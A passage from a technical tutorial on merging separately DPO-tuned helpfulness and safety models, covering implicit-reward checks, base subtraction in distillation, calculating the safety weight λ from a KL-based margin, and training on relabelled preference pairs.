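The most basic check is accuracy on held-out pairs. The helpfulness ratio should usually be higher for the response that people found more helpful, and the safety ratio for the one they found safer. The held-out set needs to be large enough to distinguish a weak ratio from guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points either way with 200 pairs and under 2 with 3,000, roughly the size of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K's test set.

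Published accuracies for DPO's implicit rewards vary widely. In *RM-Bench*, implicit rewards beat explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4%, while four explicit reward models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. On the safety portion, it scored 55.0% and the explicit models scored between 63.2% and 73.2%. A widely used DPO model can therefore be a poor judge of preferences it was not tuned on. Because the *RMGAP* comparison did not hold the training data fixed, it cannot show that implicit rewards are inherently worse. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also links weak performance to differences in training data, so the check should use prompts like those the team will use to train the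 combined model.

When every pair has both labels, testing each ratio against the other component's labels is also useful. A safety ratio that predicts helpfulness almost as well as safety probably reflects a preference common to both, which the sum would count twice.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps, which affects the sum. Huang and colleagues therefore also checked calibration, meaning whether responses that a ratio favours with 80% confidence win about 80% of the time. On the test set, their components' log-probabilities were less well calibrated overall than two explicit reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Fitting an effective coefficient removes the part of this error that comes from confidence being too high or too low throughout.

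**Length** should be checked separately because a sum over more tokens can grow larger. *Limite 1B* gives this as its reason for averaging, since part of the gap between the summed ratios of two responses with different lengths reflects length and not quality. The team compares only responses to the same prompt because implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts. For each pair, it computes the difference in log ratio and the difference in token count, then correlates the two across pairs.

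If the correlation is strong, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) offers a correction. It subtracts a fixed penalty per token from the implicit reward, set so that the chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. This suits a helpfulness ratio that rewards padding. It is riskier for a safety ratio, which should favour refusals on dangerous prompts, because refusals tend to be short and forcing the lengths to match could remove some of the safety preference. A better test for the safety component is to compare refusals with each other and full answers with each other.

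The last check compares the spread of the two rewards, measured as the standard deviation across several responses to the same prompt. Suppose the helpfulness reward has a spread of 2, the safety reward has a spread of 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated. With λ = 1, their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with helpfulness and only 0.20 with safety, so the combined model would learn almost nothing about safety even though the weights are equal. A λ of 5 would give the two terms equal spread.

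A wide spread can be legitimate, since helpfulness may vary more than safety on ordinary prompts. PeCAN also compensates for a narrow safety reward by choosing λ through a margin, provided the margin is in the right units. But if the imbalance arises because one component trained for longer, it doesn't reflect what people value. Fitting the effective coefficients first and then measuring the spread helps to separate these causes.

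### Components tuned from different references

Public models rarely share a starting point. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in on-policy distillation, where a student model trains on its own outputs and one or more teachers score them. The teachers correspond to the component models and the student to the combined model. The paper's method, Δ-MOPD, separates what a teacher learned in its last stage of training from what it inherited.

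Write T for the probability that a teacher gives to the next token, B for the probability under the base from which that teacher was tuned, and A for the probability under the student's frozen starting point. Adding and subtracting ln B gives

ln( T/A ) = ln( T/B ) + ln( B/A )

The first term on the right is the shift, the change due to the teacher's own post-training. The second is the inherited difference between two bases. If a mathematics teacher's base was already wordy, the second term favours wordiness even where the teacher's training did not change it.

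Ordinary distillation from several teachers keeps both terms. Xu and colleagues compare such an "endpoint" target with one built from shifts alone:

endpoint target ∝ A ∏_i ( T_i / A )

shift target ∝ A ∏_i ( T_i / B_i )

When a teacher's base is the student's starting point, B_i = A and the teacher makes the same contribution to both targets. PeCAN is designed this way, so subtracting the base would change nothing.

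The implicit-reward identity leads to the same correction for whole responses. A component's log ratio recovers its reward only against the model it was tuned from, whereas the KL penalty can use any reference the team chooses. If component π_i came from its own base π_Bi, the product formula becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ∏_i ( π_i(y|x) / π_Bi(y|x) )^(w_i β_i / β)

A shared reference is therefore convenient but not strictly required. Without one, each component trained from a different base model requires storing and running that base model too.

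Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two of the teachers, Nemotron and JustRL, were derived from that model. The third, Polaris, was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model built on a larger base from the same family. Two-teacher runs used Nemotron and Polaris, and three-teacher runs added JustRL. Only Polaris's term differed between the two targets, so any difference in results comes from how the target represented Polaris.

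| Measure | Endpoint target | Shift target |
|---|---|---|
| Larger teacher term relative to the smaller, two teachers | 5.2 | 1.44 |
| KL divergence of target from student, two teachers | 0.152 | 0.031 |
| Mathematics score, two teachers | 28.96% | 29.10% |
| Mathematics score, three teachers | 29.39% | 33.50% |
| Science and instruction-following score, three teachers | 16.51% | 15.22% |
| Mathematics score, one teacher per prompt | 30.61% | 31.52% |

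The first two rows show why the inherited difference matters. Under the endpoint target, one teacher's term was over five times as large as the other's, and subtracting the base made the two nearly equal. For Polaris, the gradient from the pull towards its base was also about twice as large as the gradient from its shift, so the student's early updates went more towards imitating an older model than learning the new skill. The shift target was also about five times closer to the student than the endpoint target was, measured by KL divergence averaged over tokens from the target.

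These gains in balance did not always lead to better answers. With two teachers, the mathematics scores were almost equal. With three, the shift target led by 4.11 points on average, but nearly all of this came from AIME 2025, a competition test of 30 problems, where it scored 30.67% against the endpoint target's 17.33%, a difference of four problems. The two targets tied on the second mathematics test, and the endpoint target led by one point on the third. Xu and colleagues averaged over five training runs, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the AIME result, but it may depend on the particular 30 problems, which were the same for every run.

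Neither combined model matched its teachers. On the same mathematics tests, Nemotron scored 46.62%, JustRL 49.02% and Polaris 59.29%, while the best three-teacher student scored 33.50%. The students had trained for only 100 steps, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. The experiment supports subtracting the base as a better way to combine several signals, but it doesn't show whether this student was a better choice than using one of the teachers.

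The two targets gave similar results when each prompt went to a single teacher and the training batches mixed the domains. This fits the explanation that imbalance matters mainly when several signals apply to the same response. That happens when a helpfulness model is combined with a safety model, because both score every response.

With Polaris as the only teacher, running the extra base model made each Δ-MOPD update take 27% longer than an update with the endpoint method. But Δ-MOPD reached 47.90% on mathematics after 100 steps, while the endpoint method's best score was 46.54%, at step 195. Δ-MOPD therefore reached a higher score with 35% less computing time.

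*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to transfer a skill from small models to a larger one. It takes the log ratio between a stronger and a weaker version of a small model, scales it by a multiplier, and applies it to the student's own base. The small models' absolute ability cancels out in the ratio. Like the basic form of Δ-MOPD, the method requires the models to share a vocabulary.

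Xu and colleagues relaxed that requirement for a fourth teacher from the Qwen3 family. They computed its shift with its own tokenizer, copied the values to tokens with matching text, and set the shift to zero for the rest. The mathematics score rose by another 3.32 points, but science and instruction following did not improve. The two vocabularies shared 151,660 token strings and differed in only a handful, so the result is little evidence of how well the method combines models whose tokenizers split text differently.

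Xu and colleagues note that a shift from the base includes everything post-training changed, including style and confidence, so subtracting the base does not isolate a skill. They also note that subtraction does not correct for differences in scale between models' preferences. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) makes the same point about stylistic preferences, and its method therefore reinforces a change from a model's base only where a teacher supports it. Δ-MOPD gives every shift a weight of one, so a team that adapts it to safety still has to handle unequal coefficients.

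All of these teachers were reasoning models, and none of the tests measured safety, where the subtraction can remove something the team wanted. Suppose a safety model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, but its base already refused 95% of the time. The shift multiplies the odds of refusal by only 1.7, which would raise a reference's refusal rate from 10% to just 16%. The calculation correctly recovers what safety tuning added, but in this case that was little. The team would do better to tune a new safety component from its own reference, or to start from the safety model's base if the helpfulness component allows it.

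## Estimating the KL terms and setting the safety weight

Once the component models pass these checks, the only unknown left in the product formula is the safety weight λ. With PeCAN, the team decides how much safer than the reference model the combined model should be and calculates λ from that. The calculation needs only log-probabilities of responses sampled from the reference model, so the team can finish it before training the combined model. Trying several values of λ and keeping the best would require training and testing a model for each value.

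### The safety margin

Written out in full, PeCAN's constrained problem is to

maximise E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E_π[ g(x, y) ] − E_ref[ g(x, y) ] ≥ b

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference model, and all the averages, including the KL divergence, run over prompts as well as responses. The safety margin b can be negative, which allows a limited loss of safety in exchange for helpfulness. Because the constraint applies to the average, a large gain on some prompts can hide a loss on others.

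The more familiar form of this constraint is an absolute threshold, such as "the average safety score must be at least 5". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) uses one, scoring harm with an explicit cost model and capping the average cost. With explicit scores the two forms are equivalent, because subtracting the reference model's average score from the threshold gives b.

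With implicit rewards, only the margin works. Write ℓ_r and ℓ_g for the log ratios of the helpfulness and safety models to the reference. The safety score is then

g(x, y) = β ℓ_g(x, y) + β ln Z_g(x)

and Z_g(x) is unknown. More sampling doesn't reveal it. Z_g(x) is the average of exp(g/β) over reference responses, which requires g itself, while the average of π_g/π_ref over the same responses is one whatever Z_g(x) is. A threshold on the average of g therefore can't be checked. In a margin the unknown term cancels, provided both averages use the same prompts.

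A margin is also easier to choose than a cost limit, because it directly specifies the intended improvement. Chittepu and colleagues set their cost limit at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model's average cost was already low before any safety penalty.

### Deriving the dual function

With λ times the surplus over the margin added, the objective becomes

L(π, λ) = E_π[ r + λg ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ( E_ref[g] + b )

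The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L over all possible models π. The last term doesn't depend on π, and the rest is a reward minus a KL penalty, whose maximum for each prompt is β ln Z(x). Putting r + λg in place of the reward gives

D(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp( (r + λg)/β ) ] ] − λ( E_ref[g] + b )

where E_x is the average over prompts. What began as a search over all possible models is now a search over one number.

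The right λ minimises D. Any model that meets the margin has a surplus of zero or more, so for λ ≥ 0 its value of L is at least as high as its value in the original problem. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best value that the constraint allows, and minimising it gives the tightest such bound. Huang and colleagues show that this bound is exact if some model strictly exceeds the margin. The best model for the minimising λ then also solves the constrained problem.

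The slope of D tells the team which way to move λ. Let π_λ be the optimal model for a given λ. Differentiating twice gives

D′(λ) = E_{π_λ}[g] − E_ref[g] − b

D″(λ) = (1/β) E_x[ Var_{π_λ}(g) ]

The slope of D is the safety surplus. When it is negative, the model falls short of the margin and λ should rise; when it is positive, λ can fall. The second derivative is a variance, so it is never negative. D is therefore convex, and raising λ never lowers average safety. The minimum is unique as long as the safety score varies between responses to the same prompt. If the slope is positive at λ = 0, the helpfulness model meets the margin on its own and λ stays at zero.

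### Replacing the unknown average with d

D still contains E_ref[g], the reference model's average safety score, which a team without a reward model can't measure. PeCAN replaces it with a KL divergence:

d = D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_g) = −E_ref[ ℓ_g ]

This is the opposite direction from the KL penalty in the objective. Substituting the formula for g gives

E_ref[g] = −βd + β E_x[ ln Z_g(x) ]

The same substitution inside the logarithm multiplies each exponential by Z_r(x) Z_g(x)^λ, where Z_r(x) is the helpfulness model's constant. This factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it leaves the inner average as the separate terms ln Z_r(x) + λ ln Z_g(x). The Z_g terms cancel against those in E_ref[g]. The Z_r term remains, but it doesn't depend on λ and so can't affect the minimum. Dividing by β leaves

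D(λ)/β = E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp( ℓ_r + λℓ_g ) ] ] + λ( d − b/β ) + constant

and the slope becomes

D′(λ)/β = E_{π_λ}[ ℓ_g ] + d − b/β

Everything here except b and β comes from log-probabilities. The sum E_{π_λ}[ℓ_g] + d is the safety gain over the reference model, in units of β.

In the three-response example, the safety log ratios are −1.609 for the unsafe answer, 0.405 for the safe and helpful one and 0.811 for the refusal. Weighting them by the reference probabilities gives d = 0.521. At λ = 1, the combined model's average log ratio is 0.047, so its gain is 0.568. A team that sets b/β = 0.568 will therefore arrive at λ = 1. Other margins lead to other weights:

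| Safety gain required (b/β) | λ | Unsafe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.46 | 0 | 70% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.43 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.57 | 1 | 22% | 21% |
| 1.00 | 2 | 3% | 35% |
| 1.19 | 5 | under 0.1% | 65% |

The helpfulness model is less safe than the reference, so even a margin of zero requires a positive λ. A model that always refuses gains 1.33 over the reference, so no λ can satisfy a larger margin.

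A margin such as 0.568 can be judged against the safety model's own gain, which equals D_KL(π_g ‖ π_ref) + d. In the example, this gain is 0.386 + 0.521 = 0.907, so the margin requires 63% of the improvement that safety tuning achieved alone.

If the safety model's KL coefficient β_g differs from the combined model's β, the team multiplies the gain by β_g/β before subtracting b/β. The exponents inside the dual function change in the same way as in the product formula. With several safety models, each has its own margin, d and λ, and the team minimises over all the weights together. If two safety scores always rise and fall together, this minimisation can't determine their weights separately. Huang and colleagues' experiments used a single safety constraint.

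### Calculating λ from samples

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose prompts like those the combined model will train on, and sample the same number of complete responses to each from the reference model.
2. Record three log-probabilities for each response, under the reference, helpfulness and safety models. Subtract the first from the other two to get ℓ_r and ℓ_g.
3. Estimate d as minus the average of ℓ_g over all the responses.
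4. Pick a starting λ. Within each prompt, give each response a weight proportional to exp(ℓ_r + λℓ_g), scaled so that the weights sum to one. This is a softmax over the responses.
5. Take the weighted average of ℓ_g for each prompt, average these over the prompts, add d and subtract b/β. The result estimates the slope.
6. Move λ against the slope by a chosen step size, replace any negative result with zero, and repeat from step 4 until λ settles.

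The weights in step 4 let responses from the reference model stand in for responses from π_λ, which hasn't been trained yet. Methods that alternate between training and adjusting λ estimate the same slope by training a model at the current λ and measuring its safety. Reweighting takes only seconds, and the team can reuse the recorded log-probabilities for any other margin or KL coefficient.

In the example, three updates from λ = 0 with a step size of 1 give 1.03, 1.01 and 1.00. Huang and colleagues prove that this procedure, called projected gradient descent, converges quickly near the minimum. Chittepu and colleagues instead use binary search, which works because the slope only rises as λ grows. Binary search needs an upper limit for λ, and if the result is at this limit, the margin may be out of reach.

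Replacing negative values of λ with zero matters when the margin is loose. If the team in the example accepted a safety loss of 0.6, the helpfulness model would already more than meet the margin. Without the replacement, λ would be negative and the objective would reward unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Constrained DPO, for omitting this step.

### How many prompts and responses to sample

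The estimate of d is a plain average, so it is unbiased if the responses come from the reference model. The softmax-weighted average is biased because it divides one sample average by another. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this bias, but adding more prompts does not.

A small sample seldom contains the responses that a safer model would move towards, so the estimate understates the gain that λ can achieve. With one response per prompt, that response gets all the weight whatever λ is, so the weighted average equals the plain average and the estimated gain is zero. For any positive margin, λ then rises without limit. With two responses per prompt in the example, the estimated gain at λ = 1 averages 0.28, about half its true value. Even an unlimited λ raises it only to 0.569, barely past the required 0.568.

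When the margin is negative, the error can instead make λ too small. If the team accepts a loss of 0.3, the correct λ is about 0.16. With two responses per prompt, the helpfulness model's estimated loss is 0.25, so the estimated λ is zero.

Huang and colleagues measured how λ changes with the sample size. With 128 responses per prompt, λ stabilized once there were about 600 prompts, for reasonably large margins. With 1,000 prompts, λ came out too high when each prompt had fewer than about 100 responses, especially for strict margins. They conclude that a team should worry more about the number of responses per prompt than the number of prompts.

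These figures come from explicit scores. Huang and colleagues plot the dependence on prompts for MoCAN, their variant with explicit reward and safety models, so PeCAN, which uses log ratios, may need a different number. The number PeCAN needs depends on how much ℓ_r + λℓ_g varies across responses to the same prompt, because a wide spread puts nearly all the weight on a few responses. If this sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 128 responses carry about as much information as 47 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 2, they carry only as much as about 2.

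A team can check this by dividing one by the sum of the squared weights for each prompt, which gives the effective number of responses. If that number is close to one for most prompts, the calculated λ is unreliable however many prompts there are.

Explicit scores can have the same problem. Huang and colleagues' safety scores ranged from about −20 to 20, and they trained MoCAN with β = 0.1, at which a one-point lead in the combined score multiplies a response's relative weight by e^10, or about 22,000. The weighted average therefore probably depended almost entirely on the highest-scoring of the 128 responses. The highest score in a sample rises slowly as the sample grows, so a curve that looks flat at 128 may not have reached its final value.

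Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in λ that shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but it is far too loose for choosing a sample size. Even if β is 1 and the reward, the cost and the largest allowed λ are all at most 1 in absolute value, the bound requires about 240 million responses per prompt to bring the sampling error in the average cost below 0.1.

They used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for a mismatch between these prompts and later ones, they resampled the data 10,000 times, recalculated λ each time and used the 97.5th percentile. This took about two minutes. A team using PeCAN can do the same by resampling whole prompts and recalculating d each time. The spread measures how much λ depends on the choice of prompts, but not the bias from too few responses, which affects every resample alike. Using a high percentile is cautious only about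 safety and leads to more refusals.

Chittepu and colleagues applied their λ to best-of-20 sampling, which draws 20 responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score. They advise drawing at least as many responses here as when calculating λ. With fewer, the selection can't move as far from the reference model as they assumed in the calculation, so λ would be too low. λ could also be too low for a trained model if training stops short of π_λ, because the gain was calculated for π_λ itself.

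### How an error in d changes λ

At the chosen λ the slope is zero, so

E_{π_λ}[ ℓ_g ] = b/β − d

Suppose the estimate of d is too high by δ. The calculation then stops at a λ where the average log ratio is lower by δ, and the combined model misses its margin by exactly δ, in units of β. To find the change in λ, let V be the variance of ℓ_g under π_λ within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Since the average log ratio rises with λ at a rate of V,

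change in λ ≈ −δ / V

In the example, V is 0.80 at λ = 1, so the formula gives a drop in λ of 0.125 when d is overestimated by 0.1. The exact calculation gives a λ of about 0.88, which raises the probability of the unsafe answer from 22% to 27%. Underestimating d by 0.1 raises λ to about 1.13.

Leaving out d is a much larger error, and it is easy to make in code because the program still runs and returns a plausible number. This treats the reference model's average safety log ratio as zero, when it is −0.521. The calculated λ rises to about 2.8, and refusals increase from 21% to 43%. A safety test alone wouldn't expose the mistake, because the unsafe answer almost disappears.

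The same error in d changes λ more under a strict margin. At λ = 2, the example's combined model rarely gives the unsafe answer, so its log ratios vary less and V falls to 0.18. Overestimating d by 0.1 lowers λ to 1.6, and underestimating it by the same amount raises λ to 3.0. The underestimate changes λ more because V keeps shrinking as λ grows.

Chittepu and colleagues' results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model show the same flattening. Lower costs are safer, and the weights include their cautious adjustment.

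| Highest average cost allowed | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | none |

Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied λ by ten but lowered the average cost by only 0.14. A team that sees λ rise this sharply should question the margin before training.

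Sampling errors in d affect λ less if the team estimates d from the same responses as the weighted average. Suppose the unsafe answer makes up 45% of the example's sample instead of 50%, while the other two answers stay in the same ratio to each other. The estimate of d falls to 0.41. If the weighted average were exact, λ would be 1.15. But the shortage of unsafe answers also raises the weighted average, which offsets more than half of the error, so λ is 1.06. The team loses this offset if it takes d from an older run or a different set of prompts.

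### Why d can be hard to estimate

Huang and colleagues describe d as easy to estimate but don't analyse its variance. Their description is fair when the safety model gives reasonable probability to whatever the reference model produces. In the example, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 1.10 across reference responses, so 10,000 independent samples would give d to within about 0.02.

The estimate becomes much harder when safety tuning has almost eliminated some of the reference model's responses, because the amount each such response adds to d grows without limit as π_g approaches zero. If the safety model gave the unsafe answer a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, with the rest split equally between the other two responses, d would rise from 0.52 to 2.77. At one in a million, d would be 6.2, although the safety model would behave almost the same as at 0.1%. The standard deviation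 would also rise to 6.9, so the team would need about 40 times as many samples as at 10% for the same precision.

Rare responses also make estimation harder. If the reference model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 responses, 128 samples will miss it 88% of the time. Pooling prompts helps with d, which is one average over the whole sample, but not with the softmax-weighted averages, which each use the responses to a single prompt.

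The sampling settings can also exclude responses that affect the estimate of d. Huang and colleagues list top-p sampling at 0.9 as their generation setting. At every step, this drops the least likely tokens, which together hold up to about a tenth of the probability. If the reference model begins a dangerous answer 5% of the time and the safety model does so 0.01% of the time, that answer contributes 0.31 to d, but top-p sampling could exclude it completely. To estimate d as defined, a team should sample at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

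More samples can't fix an unreliable log ratio. With DPO, the safety model's log-probability for a dangerous answer may depend mainly on when training stopped. If 1% of the reference model's responses have a log ratio of −60, they add 0.60 to d, and even a small λ removes nearly all of them. Removing them can be enough to satisfy a margin of 0.568 without making the other 99% of responses any safer.

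A fixed margin can then be very misleading, as the three-response example shows. With the stricter safety model, which gives the unsafe answer only 0.1% of the time, b/β = 0.568 leads to a λ of 0.18, and the combined model gives the unsafe answer 41% of the time, compared with 22% under the more lenient safety model. If the team instead sets the margin at 63% of the safety model's own gain, the same share as the original margin, that rate falls to about 18%.

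A team can spot this problem by listing the responses that contribute most to d. If a small share of responses accounts for most of the total, the team can set a minimum for the log ratio, for example −10, and treat everything below it as equally unsafe. It then has to use the limited values everywhere: in d, in the softmax weights and in the scores that label pairs for training. Otherwise it will calculate λ for one safety reward and train the combined model on another.

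## Training on relabelled preference pairs

Once the team has λ, the product formula gives the ideal probability of every response, and the team can train a network towards it. PeCAN does this with pairs of responses, the format that DPO already uses. The component models take the annotators' place:

1. Take a prompt and its two responses, y₁ and y₂, from an existing preference dataset, and set the human labels aside.
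2. Score each response as s(x, y) = β[ ln( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ ln( π_g(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].
3. Draw a pseudo-preference at random, letting y₁ win with probability σ( s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) ).
4. Train the combined model on these labels with the DPO loss, using the same reference model and β.

If the component models were trained with KL coefficients other than β, their coefficients β_r and β_g replace β in the two terms of the score. The loss still uses the combined model's β.

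In the three-response example, with β and λ both at 1, the unsafe answer A scores −1.27 and the safe and helpful answer B scores 0.18. The gap is 1.455 before rounding, so B wins with probability 0.81. A deliberately wins the other 19% of draws, because the combined model learns how large the gap should be from how often each answer wins. At β = 0.1, the same probability ratios would give B only a 54% chance of winning. A single label then carries little information unless the log ratios differ by much more, as they can in long responses.

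### Why the labels lead to the joint optimum

Let p be the probability that y₁ wins, and let u be β times the gap between the combined model's own log ratios for y₁ and y₂. Averaged over the random label, the DPO loss for the pair is

−p ln σ(u) − (1 − p) ln σ(−u)

Its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − p, which is zero only when u equals s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂). At the minimum, the combined model's log ratios therefore have the same gaps as the scores. If this is true of every pair, then

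π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( s(x, y)/β )

and putting in the score gives the product formula.

The argument assumes unlimited data, so that the share of wins settles at p. It also assumes that a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough to link A and C, since the two gaps add up to the gap between A and C. Finally, the network must be expressive enough to match all the gaps at once. Huang and colleagues trained small adapters and left the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged, so their network was much more restricted than the argument assumes.

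If all three conditions hold, the source of the responses doesn't matter. A pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much in the loss, but this doesn't move the loss's minimum. When the network can't match every gap, it fits the common pairs better than the rare ones.

The score omits d and the safety margin. The full objective would add λ(βd − b) to each response's score, but this term is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. An error in d can still affect the labels through λ.

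### Sampled, hard and soft labels

A team could instead always label the higher-scoring response the winner (a hard label), use the probability 0.81 as the label (a soft label), or minimise the squared difference between u and the score gap. The table compares these options for B against A. The size of an update is the slope of the loss with respect to u.

| Training signal | First update | Update once u = 1.455 | Final u |
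|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled label | 0.50, towards B in 81% of draws and A in 19% | 0.19 towards B (81%) or 0.81 towards A (19%) | 1.455, given many draws |
| Hard label | 0.50 towards B | 0.19 towards B | no limit |
| Soft label | 0.31 towards B | none | 1.455 |
| Squared difference | 2.91 towards B | none | 1.455 |

Sampled labels are right on average but noisy, and the noise continues after the model reaches its target. Huang and colleagues built the labelled dataset before training and made three passes over it, so each pair had the same label every time. If a network memorises the labels, the loss pushes u towards infinity in the direction of each label, including the 19% that favour A. Drawing new labels on each pass would reduce this problem.

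Hard labels remove the randomness but also discard the size of the gap, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. They can also make calculating λ pointless, because different values can produce the same labels. In the example, any λ between 0.64 and 2.42 ranks B above C and C above A, even though the product formula gives the unsafe answer a probability of 22% at λ = 1 and 3% at λ = 2.

Training on soft labels gives the same average update as training on sampled labels, without the sampling noise. Chen and colleagues extend soft labels to any number of responses per prompt by dividing the scores by a temperature and applying a softmax. They prove that the optimum has the usual exponential form, and that the method approaches hard-label DPO as the temperature falls to zero. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data with four responses per prompt, using explicit ratings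 as the scores rather than log ratios. The gain was modest. With soft labels the model scored 7.63 on MT-bench, a set of test conversations marked out of ten, against 7.38 for DPO on all six possible pairs. In direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, soft labels won 56.9% of the time, but a version of DPO with extra pairs won 58.1%.

The squared-difference loss makes updates proportional to the remaining error. The model therefore learns large gaps faster than it does with soft labels, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps. But this also lets a few extreme log ratios, which are often the least reliable, dominate training, so soft labels are the safer default. A team that already has the scores has little reason to sample labels, except that sampled labels work with unmodified DPO code.

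### Tuning for safety from the helpfulness model

A team with human safety labels can avoid the combined score altogether. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, propose SACPO, which tunes a model for helpfulness and then tunes the result for safety. In the second stage, the helpfulness model becomes the reference and the KL coefficient becomes β/λ:

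maximise E_π[ g(x, y) ] − (β/λ) D_KL(π ‖ π_r)

Multiplying this objective by λ gives the reward λg with the original β, so the second stage reaches the joint optimum, as the product formula implied. This requires the helpfulness stage to have reached its optimum and both stages to use reverse KL, because the proof multiplies their exponential solutions. The safety stage must also compute its KL penalty against π_r. If it used π_ref instead, its optimum would be proportional to π_ref exp(λg/β), which doesn't include the helpfulness reward. Any helpfulness that remained from the first stage would be due to incomplete training.

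One can also reverse the order, tuning for safety with β/λ and then for helpfulness with β. Wachi and colleagues tried both orders on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, with GPT-4 as judge. The results were broadly similar, but the orders differed noticeably at some settings, especially when the second coefficient was 0.01. They suspect this gap arose because the network was not expressive enough or because DPO stopped short of its optimum. The safety test had only 83 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could not detect small differences.

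SACPO lets each stage use its own prompts and training method. Wachi and colleagues also tried KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which needs only single responses marked good or bad. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, but DPO followed by KTO did much worse, for reasons they could not establish. SACPO's main drawback is that it does not calculate λ. Wachi and colleagues tested a range of values, and each required another run of the second stage.

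The derivation also suggests a variant for a team that has both component models but no labels. The team could label pairs using only the safety score, β ln(π_g/π_ref), and tune the helpfulness model on them with coefficient β/λ. The optimum is the same as PeCAN's. Errors in the helpfulness ratio would no longer affect the labels, and training would start from a model that is already helpful, whereas PeCAN starts from the reference model and has to train for helpfulness again.

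### Updating the weight during training

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) presents Constrained DPO, which adjusts λ during training. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each round trains a model on pseudo-preferences from r + λg, measures how far that model's safety is from the requirement, and adjusts λ accordingly. Ten rounds would take ten training runs, or 150 hours if each took 15 hours, as one PeCAN run did.

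In return, Constrained DPO adjusts λ using the safety that training actually achieved, whereas PeCAN predicts safety by reweighting responses from the reference model. If training regularly falls short of the optimum, Constrained DPO can compensate by raising λ. Wachi and colleagues object that measurements of a language model's safety are noisy, which makes repeated updates unstable. A compromise that takes less compute is to calculate λ once, train, measure safety, and repeat only if the model misses its safety margin.

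### Using the other reward as a margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, take a different approach with multi-objective DPO (MODPO). MODPO trains on human labels for one quality and subtracts a margin for the others. To see where the margin comes from, solve the joint optimum for the safety reward:

g(x, y) = (1/λ)[ β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

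Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula for the safety labels and write Δ for the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's. The loss is then

−ln σ( (1/λ)[ β Δ ln(π/π_ref) − Δr ] )

In the example, B leads A by 2.015 on safety and trails by 0.560 on helpfulness. The loss is lowest when the combined model's gap is 1.455, which is also PeCAN's target.

Wachi and colleagues list the need for reward models as a weakness of MODPO. However, MODPO can compute its margin from an implicit reward, because the loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Replacing r with β ln(π_r/π_ref) turns the expression inside the sigmoid into (β/λ) Δ ln(π/π_r), which makes the loss the same as in SACPO's safety stage. MODPO with an implicit margin therefore differs from SACPO only in where training starts, which would normally be the reference model for MODPO and is the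 helpfulness model for SACPO. A team that already has a helpfulness model would probably do better to start from it.

Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or beat existing methods on safety alignment and long-form question answering, using a third as much computation as multi-objective reinforcement learning. Because the comparison is with reinforcement learning, it isn't evidence that MODPO is better than PeCAN or SACPO.

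### Later methods and their costs

*SafeDPO* (2025) trains in one stage and adds one setting to DPO. It needs preference pairs and safety indicators, which mark each response as safe or unsafe. Its target distribution gives unsafe responses zero probability, whereas PeCAN only requires safety to improve on average. In the example, removing A from the helpfulness model's distribution and rescaling the rest leaves B at 80% and refusals at 20%. A team with only component models can't use *SafeDPO*, because an implicit reward has no known zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

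Two methods from 2026 keep adjustable safety requirements. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* maximises one objective subject to minimum levels for the others, as PeCAN does, and works directly from preference pairs. *Cat-DPO* sets a separate margin for each category of harm. It tightens the margin while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes it afterwards. In tests on two base models, this narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. A single average like PeCAN's can hide that gap. Cat-DPO requires knowing which category each prompt belongs to.

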